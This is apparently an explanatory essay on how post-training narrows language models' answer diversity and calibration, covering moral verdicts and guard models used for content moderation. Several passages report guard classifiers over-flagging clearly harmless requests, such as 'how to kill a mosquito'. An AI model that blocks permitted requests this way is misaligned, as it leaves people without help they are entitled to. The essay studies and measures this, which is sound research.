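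Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released a version from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished Think model, which reasons before it answers, kept 38% of the pre-trained model's diversity, and the finished Instruct model, which answers directly, kept 34%.

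Most of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. This stage removed 62% of the original diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct, and DPO then removed another 23% in Instruct. Versions trained only on rewards, without either stage, kept 93%.

This is only weak evidence that rewards are harmless, because four of the six reward-only versions were trained on mathematics or code. Their rewards did little to favor one moral view over another, and the formula predicts little change in that case. The examples seem to matter more. Think was trained on the output of two other models, while Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources and regained some of the diversity that Think had lost. The two sets of examples also differ in other ways, so this association doesn't establish that the wider range of sources caused the recovery.

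Diversity of meaning also differs from disagreement between verdicts. Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, so losing it was an improvement. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity, yet its answers still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

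Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a test closer to asking for the same verdict repeatedly. They gave models a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one random choice at a time. The average total variation distance from the target was about 0.2 for the pre-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the post-trained versions. On the 70 to 30 target alone, however, post-training improved Llama's result. Mistral's post-training didn't use rewards based on human preferences, so such rewards are not the only cause of the increase in distance.

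In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, the distance from the targets grew at every stage, from 0.24 after pre-training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. More training does not always increase the distance, since a version of Qwen trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly without instructions, came slightly closer to the targets than the original.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately used training data that favoured one side of a disagreement about values, which neither study above did. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to choose one side, using example answers, DPO or a reward with a penalty.

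All three methods made the trained side dominant, even in models that had leaned the other way. Models trained on example answers chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training, and to answers in the models' own words. This is strong evidence that one-sided training can cause collapse on questions of value, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because commercial training mixes many aims.

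*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning pushed the probabilities of two labels towards 0 and 1. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared post-trained versions of Olmo 3 on moral dilemmas and found that the type of post-training affected the gap between a model's judgments of what people should do and its predictions of what they would do. It concludes only that post-training may make moral reasoning more prescriptive.

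### Connecting moral framing to the verdict

Post-training may also change which information a verdict depends on. Konrad and colleagues tested this in *Decoded but Unused*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They then asked the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, whether the actions were justified.

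Probes could distinguish the sympathetic version from the condemning one with 92% accuracy in the pre-trained model and 97% in the instruction-tuned model. But the framing affected only the tuned model's answers. The sympathetic version raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 12.18 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the pre-trained one.

To see what tuning had changed, the researchers compared two directions in the activations, one that separates the framings and one that separates "yes" from "no" in the output. At the layer where the tuned model's directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.04 before tuning. Disabling ten specific attention heads in the tuned model removed 59% of the framing's effect, while disabling ten random heads removed almost none. Nine other instruction-tuned models also gave more favourable verdicts on the sympathetic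 versions.

Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connects an existing representation to the judgment. But the pre-trained model may have been bad at answering yes-or-no questions. If so, the framing might have affected its judgments in a more natural format. Liga and colleagues had models complete phrases about an act and found that instruction tuning hardly changed how the moral effects were divided among the attention heads. It mainly changed the size of the effects, which fell by 48% in the smallest Llama model and rose by 20% in the largest Qwen.

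Sympathetic framing also differs from a lower degree of wrongness, so the experiment does not show that tuning connects a grade to the verdict. It does give a reason not to idealize pre-trained models. If a pre-trained model's answers about the mother split evenly, the split may reflect considerations on both sides, or the answers may not depend on what she did.

Framing shifted the tuned model's logit difference by large amounts. The average was about −12 for the condemning versions, −8 for the abstract ones and 0.1 for the sympathetic ones. A difference of −8 gives "yes" a probability of 0.03%, so even the abstract wording usually produced a near-certain "no".

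Supervised fine-tuning may again be the stage that matters. In 13 open models, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found that this stage, and not later preference training, reshaped the part of the activations that carries the moral signal. But the fine-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues showed that a model can learn new verdicts while its internal categories stay largely the same.

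### One word at temperature zero

The answer format can discard a graded judgment that remains after training. A forced choice at a temperature of zero always selects the more probable answer, so a model that gives "wrong" a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99.6% will both output "wrong" in every run.

Raising the temperature brings back the first model's 60 to 40 split, but no single temperature can correct the second model on every case. In the example above, the reward added 5 to the difference between the logits, whereas temperature divides that difference. A temperature of about 13 would return the mother's case to 60 to 40. But if another case had started at 95 to 5 and received the same extra reward, that temperature would leave it at about 64 to 36, making a clear case look borderline. Jang and colleagues found a logit difference of 14 on some of their targets and calculated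 that a 70 to 30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the service they used allows at most 2.

Letting a model write freely can reveal more than asking it to choose between options. Some of the models Dierking and colleagues trained would no longer choose the opposite side's option when told to, but could still argue for that side in their own words. With further training, they lost much of this ability too. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to cause the narrower range of answers, since the diversity did not return when Karouzos and colleagues switched reasoning off in Think.

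The answer format can also influence training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for high scores encourages guessing. A benchmark that accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong" would similarly give no credit for the answer that people disagree about the mother.

### Should a model mirror the public?

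Whether this needs fixing depends on what the model is for. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population calls the mother's act wrong, such a model calls it wrong 60% of the time. In their tests, almost all the pre-trained models matched people's survey answers more closely than their post-trained versions did.

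This is a sensible goal for a model that stands in for survey respondents. Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend it everywhere, because such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and its random variation would be unwelcome in customer service. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists users worldwide, a local community, experts and marginalized groups as options, and warns that the result may seem neutral without being so.

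There is also a case for taking a position. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that it seems impossible to take no view without refusing to answer, and that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade. If a 40% minority is mistaken, a model that gave the minority's answer 40% of the time would give bad advice to 40% of the people who asked.

Mirroring also does little for the individual user. If the mother asks once, she gets one of the two verdicts and learns nothing about the disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that people should be able to see a conflict of values while they deliberate, which no mix of answers across users can guarantee. A single reply that sets out the reasonable views, which Sorensen and colleagues call *Overton pluralism*, would show her the conflict better. *Overton Pluralistic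 Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to write such replies.

Dierking and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer chooses a target mix of views and adds a second penalty for departing from it. For a single question, the optimal odds of each view lie between the odds the reward alone would produce and the target odds. With equal weight on both, a reward optimum of 99.6% and a target of 60% would give about 95%. In practice, they measure the mix across many questions together, because estimating it for each one would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target while always condemning the mother and always excusing someone else.

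They also accept that a narrow default can be useful if users can override it, but their experiments show how training can make it harder to override. As the trained side became dominant, the models got worse at answering from the other side when instructed to. On most of the questions where they failed, they also failed to identify which answer belonged to which side, though the researchers did not establish that one failure caused the other. A little extra training in matching answers to sides raised both abilities in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its default view.

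## What happens to borderline cases in harm classification

Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about the mother can argue with it or ask somebody else, but that is harder when a model sorts content in the background. Online platforms use models to help decide which posts to remove. AI companies also use *guard models*, usually small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, to check users' requests and chatbots' replies. These systems must end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a post. A graded score is still useful before that decision because it lets the operator choose how much doubt to accept and which posts a person should review.

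### From a post to an action

Suppose another parent answers the mother on a forum: "When my son stopped eating, I put an app on his phone that copied his messages to mine. It may have saved his life." The forum bans privacy violations, which *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper presenting a guard model, defines as content that "facilitates surveillance, doxxing, or unauthorized data collection" (doxxing is publishing someone's private details). The reply suggests a way to spy on someone, but the writer used it on their own sick child, and moderators would probably disagree about whether the reply breaks the rule.

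In a typical system, the operator's software puts the policy and the post into a prompt that asks whether the post is safe or unsafe. The score is the guard model's probability for "unsafe", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. If the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, the post gets the label "unsafe". The system then acts on the label, for example by deleting the post, hiding it behind a warning or sending it to a moderator. The action can also depend on the category of harm. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish classifier meant to point people who write about self-harm to support instead of simply blocking them.

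### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless post (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the post costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the post is harmless. Leaving it up costs p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

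p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms with *p* gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a wrongful flag are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

Suppose a calibrated guard gives the reply about the app a score of 0.30. Leaving the reply up has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.7, so the operator should flag it. A collapsed guard might give the same reply a score of 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the same rule would lead the operator to leave up a reply that should be flagged.

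Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the collapsed guard gives many borderline posts the same score as clearly harmless ones. The table covers 1,000 posts. Of these, 600 are clearly harmless, 100 are clearly harmful, and three groups of 100 have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of being harmful, respectively. The calibrated guard's scores match these chances. The collapsed guard scores the 60% group and the clearly harmful posts at 0.99, and all the others at 0.01.

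| Threshold | Posts flagged by the calibrated guard | Posts flagged by the collapsed guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 200 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two guards make the same decisions. When the operator lowers the threshold to 0.2, the collapsed guard's decisions don't change, but the calibrated guard flags another 100 posts, 30 of them harmful. This avoids 30 misses, which would have carried a total penalty of 120, and adds 70 wrongful flags, which carry a total penalty of 70.

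Extreme scores are sometimes still useful. If the collapsed guard gave clearly harmless posts 0.001 and doubtful ones 0.02, a threshold of 0.01 would separate them. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studied a similar problem, using a score to decide which inputs a simpler model can safely handle. Correcting the scores cut their calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs sent to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage points, because that share depended mainly on how well the scores ranked the inputs. An operator can therefore work around overconfidence by adjusting the threshold if the scores rank posts correctly, but thresholds very close to 0 or 1 are more sensitive to chance, and no threshold can separate posts with the same score.

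### Are guard models' scores graded?

Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort a guard's labels into bins by confidence, the probability it gave to the label it chose, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here *n_b* is the number of labels in the bin and *N* is the total. If a guard is 95% confident in 100 labels and 75 of them are right, the gap for that bin is 20 percentage points.

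Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% for users' requests and from 11% to 28% for chatbots' replies. On one benchmark, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned most of their labels with over 90% confidence. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank request a 91% probability of being safe, but only 53% when the request was the single word "unsafe".

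The researchers tried to correct the scores by adjusting the temperature, using a value chosen on one benchmark for all the others. For replies, this lowered the original Llama Guard's ECE from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised that of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Two other methods gave similarly mixed results.

Some newer guards do better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard called LLaDA-Guard to compare two explanations of a text:

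score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely they are, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Every word can contribute to the score, so a single alarming phrase should matter less. When the researchers revealed requests a little at a time, other guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

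Models seem to give more extreme scores when they reason before classifying a case. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared classification with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it pushed most scores close to 0 or 1. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

This matters because most traffic is harmless. With reasoning, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 77% of harmful texts at the usual threshold and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. If 1% of a million daily requests were harmful, it would catch about 7,700 of them and block about 151,000 harmless ones. An operator would want a much stricter threshold. At one that wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts, the model caught 40% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 14% with it.

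Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an even more extreme case in a guard that reasons about text and images. Its scores were pinned at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and at the same 1% limit it kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful texts it catches). A fresh chain of reasoning changed just 2.5% of its verdicts on text, so asking it again would have revealed little hidden uncertainty. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%. The two guards also differ in their underlying models and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as well as Chegini and colleagues' experiment does.

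Scores that work well on familiar material may not work as well on new material. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a threshold chosen so that a small guard model would classify at least 80% of cases itself and pass on the rest. On three new benchmarks, a version trained without a penalty for poor calibration classified only 34% to 42% of cases itself. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a text also shifts guard models' scores, even though its meaning stays the same, and that small models are especially affected. Training a guard model to give paraphrases similar scores also improved its calibration.

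### How people judge the same material

A guard model's score is only as clear as the definition of harm it relies on. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured disagreement about harm by collecting ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For 350 of the conversations, they kept ratings from 104 Americans, who each judged all of them. Another 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the United States. Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias and misinformation. Experts separately classed the degree of harm in about a fifth of the 350 conversations as "debatable".

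Most projects of this kind use three to five raters per item, which is too few to show how opinion is split. Suppose 60% of people would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe only 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time. With 104 raters, the majority would call it unsafe about 98% of the time. In a small project, the official label of a borderline case therefore depends partly on who happened to rate it.

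Raters also differ in how readily they use the top of a scale. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 people answer ten questions about social media comments, 50,070 in all. They combined the answers with an extended version of the Rasch formula behind the threshold model:

ln( P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1) ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

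In this formula, *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how hard it is to get a high rating on this question, *α* is how reluctant this rater is to give high ratings, and *τₖ* is how hard it is to move up to rating *k* from the one below. If θ − δ − τₖ is 1, a rater with an α of 0 chooses rating *k* over the one below 73% of the time, and a rater with an α of 2 does so 27% of the time. Both may be using the scale consistently even though they disagree about the comment.

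The resulting scores range from supportive speech to calls for genocide and are precise enough to distinguish five or six levels. This is good evidence that hatefulness comes in degrees, but these are mostly degrees of severity, and a mildly hateful comment can be clearly hateful rather than borderline.

How often disagreement occurs depends heavily on which texts researchers choose. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of chatbot replies were ambiguous to its annotators. One example told someone to go back to a certain region, which could be an insult or ordinary advice. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), by contrast, deliberately collected requests that a strong guard had misclassified. Annotators rated them on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and they agreed most at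 the two ends. After the researchers reduced the scale to two labels, agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. (*Kappa* is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

People and models may also find different texts clear. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studied moralizations, which are passages that use a moral value to support a demand, such as "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering". Labelling them is similar to classifying harm, though the study did not test harm itself. Five people and 35 model configurations (five models with seven prompts each) judged 150 German texts. The models agreed that 43% of the texts were moralizations and that 24% were not. The people agreed that 22% were moralizations and that 57% were not.

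Part of this difference arises because the models applied the label more often, to 59% of the texts, while the three experts applied it to 38% on average and the two students to less than a quarter. A group that applies a label more often will also agree on it more often. The models also seemed to respond to moral vocabulary, since they often flagged neutral passages that contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility". On 12 of the 150 texts, at least 80% of the configurations gave one answer and at least 80% of the people gave the other. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a case is clear to people.

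### Why benchmarks flatter classifiers

Suppose a benchmark contains 950 clear cases and 50 borderline ones. A collapsed guard is 99% confident in every label, gets all the clear cases right and agrees with the official label on half of the borderline ones. Its accuracy is 97.5% and its ECE is 1.5%, lower than that of any guard above. On the borderline cases alone, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 49 percentage points.

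Benchmarks also tend to contain a much larger share of harmful texts than ordinary traffic does. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. It flagged 65% of the comments that human raters had marked as toxic and 19% of the others. At those rates, 78% of its flags would be correct on a benchmark with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. But Haiku flagged 22.3% of all the comments, which implies that the raters had marked only about 8% as toxic. We calculate that only 22% of its flags agreed with the human label.

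When a guard disagrees with a benchmark, the benchmark's label may be the problem. GLiGuard's developers inspected some of its errors and judged that a substantial share came from ambiguous or questionable official labels. They had an interest in that conclusion, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists many similar cases from two widely used benchmarks, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. For example, models acting as annotators divided over slightly unethical replies and over requests set in a hypothetical scenario, though each of these items has only one official label.

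Official labels also depend on each benchmark's policy. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows results for the largest version from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

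| Mode | ToxicChat | Aegis | Average of seven benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Better mode for each benchmark | 82.8 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

We calculated the first two averages. The report gives only the third, which no single setting achieves. An operator who doesn't know which mode suits a new forum should expect something closer to 86. The large swings do show that the middle label contains information, because moving it changes many decisions. Qwen3Guard also ranked texts very well in Lek and colleagues' tests, though its F1 on some benchmarks was poor at the standard threshold. Those poor scores seem to come more from where the threshold is set than from a lack of gradation.

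### Harmless requests that look harmful

The benchmarks XSTest and PHTest test whether models overreact to alarming words. PHTest includes requests such as "how to kill a mosquito", which are untypical of harmless requests but clearly harmless. A guard that scores one of them 0.5 is wrongly scoring an untypical request as if it were a borderline case.

Lek and colleagues report how many harmless PHTest requests each guard let through, along with its average F1 on six other benchmarks:

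| Guard | Harmless requests let through | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 95% | 78 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 88% | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80% | 83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% | 70 |

WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard score almost the same on the ordinary benchmarks, but WildGuard blocks nearly twice as many harmless requests. A high pass rate alone is weak evidence that a model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, since ShieldGemma's largest version achieves it partly by flagging very few requests of any kind.

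Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem of flagging safe replies. On replies to XSTest requests, the reasoning version of Llama that Chegini and colleagues trained caught 97% of harmful replies but also flagged 18% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of safe replies, it caught no harmful replies, because some safe replies scored as high as the highest-scoring harmful ones.

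### Training on votes or on a scale

The arithmetic of cross-entropy loss suggests that training on the share of people who chose a label should preserve gradation that majority labels remove. Wróbel and colleagues did this with 6,885 Polish texts rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. If 66% of a text's raters called it hateful, the training label was 0.66. The better of their two final models predicted these shares with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.12. This is encouraging, but the error could be larger on cases that divided raters, because it covers five categories and most texts clearly don't belong to most of them. The researchers also didn't report results for an otherwise identical model trained on majority labels, which would show how much the proportional labels helped.

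The scoring method can penalise a perfect prediction. A text counts as hateful if at least 60% of raters called it hateful, but a model's prediction counts as "hateful" if it is above 0.5. If four of seven raters chose the label, the text counts as not hateful, so a model that predicts exactly 0.57 is marked wrong.

Operators can at least adjust such a classifier. After the first version proved too sensitive to texts about crime, the researchers changed a threshold. On real user requests, the smaller model then wrongly flagged 0.6% of safe texts, down from 1.2%. On a separate collection made up mostly of requests about crime, the share of harmful texts it caught fell from 70% to 56%. The paper attributes the whole difference to the threshold, but the error in predicting raters' shares also changed, so the scores must have changed too.

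Severity scales have produced smaller gains. Kennedy and colleagues' best model predicted the answers to all ten questions and combined them into a hate score, which correlated with the human score at 0.843, compared with 0.839 when the score was predicted directly. The ten questions may still be worth asking, because a moderator can see from the answers why a comment scored highly. In *Paved with True Intents*, replacing a benchmark's labels with new human ratings on a four-point scale raised the average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. More careful labeling may explain this gain as much as the scale does.

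A middle label helps if the system uses it. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis Guard's training data had a "needs caution" label for borderline texts, but one version of the guard was trained to treat them all as unsafe and another to treat them all as safe. The operator can choose between the two policies but can't see which texts were doubtful. By contrast, annotators for the benchmark in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) rated replies from 1 to 10 and gave borderline ones a 5 or 6, where disagreement could trigger a second inspection.

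An operator could also ask a model to state what share of reviewers would call a post harmful, since stated distributions matched people's moral ratings better than repeated sampling did. A model's stated confidence in its own label is a poor substitute. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Chegini and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, stated confidence caught 10% of harmful texts and token probabilities caught 31%. The model seems to use too few different numbers for an operator to set a fine threshold. (Reshaping a model's representations, as Li and colleagues did, made it more robust to disguised requests, but they did not test whether it produced better graded scores.)

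### Several judges, abstention and human review

Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Becker and colleagues' study, a majority vote of five models did slightly worse than the best single model. The models responded to the same vocabulary, so they were probably often wrong on the same cases. Chegini and colleagues had more success averaging the scores of one model with and without reasoning. On most data sets, the average roughly matched the better of the two, and sometimes beat it. But they tested this on detecting false statements, and it may not work as well for classifying harm.

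A more promising option is *abstention*, in which the guard decides only the cases it is confident about. When Na's guard abstained on the least confident half of its cases, its error rate was 5.5% on the rest, compared with 17.2% on all cases. That is a large improvement, but half of the cases still need to be decided some other way. The figures also imply an error rate of about 29% on the cases it skipped, so it would have been right about most of them.

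The earlier cost rule also shows when to send a post to a reviewer. Suppose a wrongful flag costs 1, a miss costs 4, a review costs 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the probability that a post is harmful, leaving it up has an expected cost of 4*p*, which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is below 0.125. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, which is less than the cost of a review when *p* is above 0.5. Posts that score between 0.125 and 0.5 should go to a reviewer. The reply about the app, at 0.30, should be reviewed because the best automatic decision, flagging it, would cost 0.7. A collapsed guard would send almost no posts to reviewers, even if many reviewers were available, because it would give few posts a score in this range.

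Reviewers can be wrong about borderline cases, and there may not be a clear right answer. If moderators would split 60 to 40 over the reply, sending it to one of them mostly replaces the model's arbitrary answer with a person's. Review helps more when the moderator can find information the guard model did not have, such as the child's age or the writer's other posts. If moderators still disagree, the forum needs a panel or a rule for breaking ties. In the study of ambiguous chatbot replies, two annotators discussed each reply and labelled it harmless by convention.

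### The share of reviewers and the chance of harm

The cost rule needs a probability, but a guard's score can differ from the share of reviewers who call a post harmful, depending on how its training labels combine their votes. If 30% of reviewers call the reply about the app harmful, an ideal guard trained on individual votes would score it 0.30. If each label were instead the majority vote of three randomly chosen reviewers, the ideal score would be 0.22, the chance that at least two of the three call the reply harmful. With panels of a hundred, it would be almost 0. Each guard would be perfectly calibrated to its own labels, but at a threshold of 0.2 the first two would flag the reply and the last would not.

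None of these numbers measures the chance that the reply leads to harm. A cleaning tip that combines two household products may look innocent to nearly every reviewer and still poison someone with the fumes, while an offensive joke may strike 70% of reviewers as harmful and injure nobody. If the penalty for a miss represents injuries, the operator needs an estimate of how likely an injury is, and more votes won't provide it. Chemists, doctors, or records of what happened after similar posts might. The studies above all compare guards with labels that someone assigned, so their calibration figures don't measure how often the texts hurt anyone.

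For some policies, the share of reviewers who object to the content is the right measure. A forum that bans vulgar language, for example, may want to remove what most of its members find vulgar. Wróbel and colleagues treat safety in general as a matter of social consensus. This approach is reasonable for vulgarity but riskier for instructions whose dangers most people can't judge.

### The case for sharp rules

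Treating similar cases alike sometimes matters more than giving the best answer in each case. A forum member who loses an account over a post will want to know why a nearly identical post stayed up. A graded score can produce that result if a slight change of wording moves it across the threshold, say from 0.19 to 0.21. Moderators who rely on their own sense of harm can also drift in their judgments, as the students in Levari and colleagues' ethics board study did when unethical proposals became rare.

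The forum could reduce these problems by replacing "facilitates surveillance" with a rule such as "Do not name software for secretly reading another person's messages." Members can check a post against the rule before they publish it, and two moderators who disagree about parental duty can still agree on whether the post names any such software. Such a rule is most useful for penalties that are hard to undo, such as permanent bans, and for categories where the law already specifies what is prohibited. A guard can also apply the rule, and it will have fewer borderline cases to score.

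The rule's drawback is that it will sometimes give an answer few people would choose. The parent's reply mentions "an app" without naming it, so it stays up. If the parent had named the app to help another frightened family, the forum would have to take the reply down. Yet a jealous husband's post about reading his wife's messages could stay up as long as he left out the app's name.
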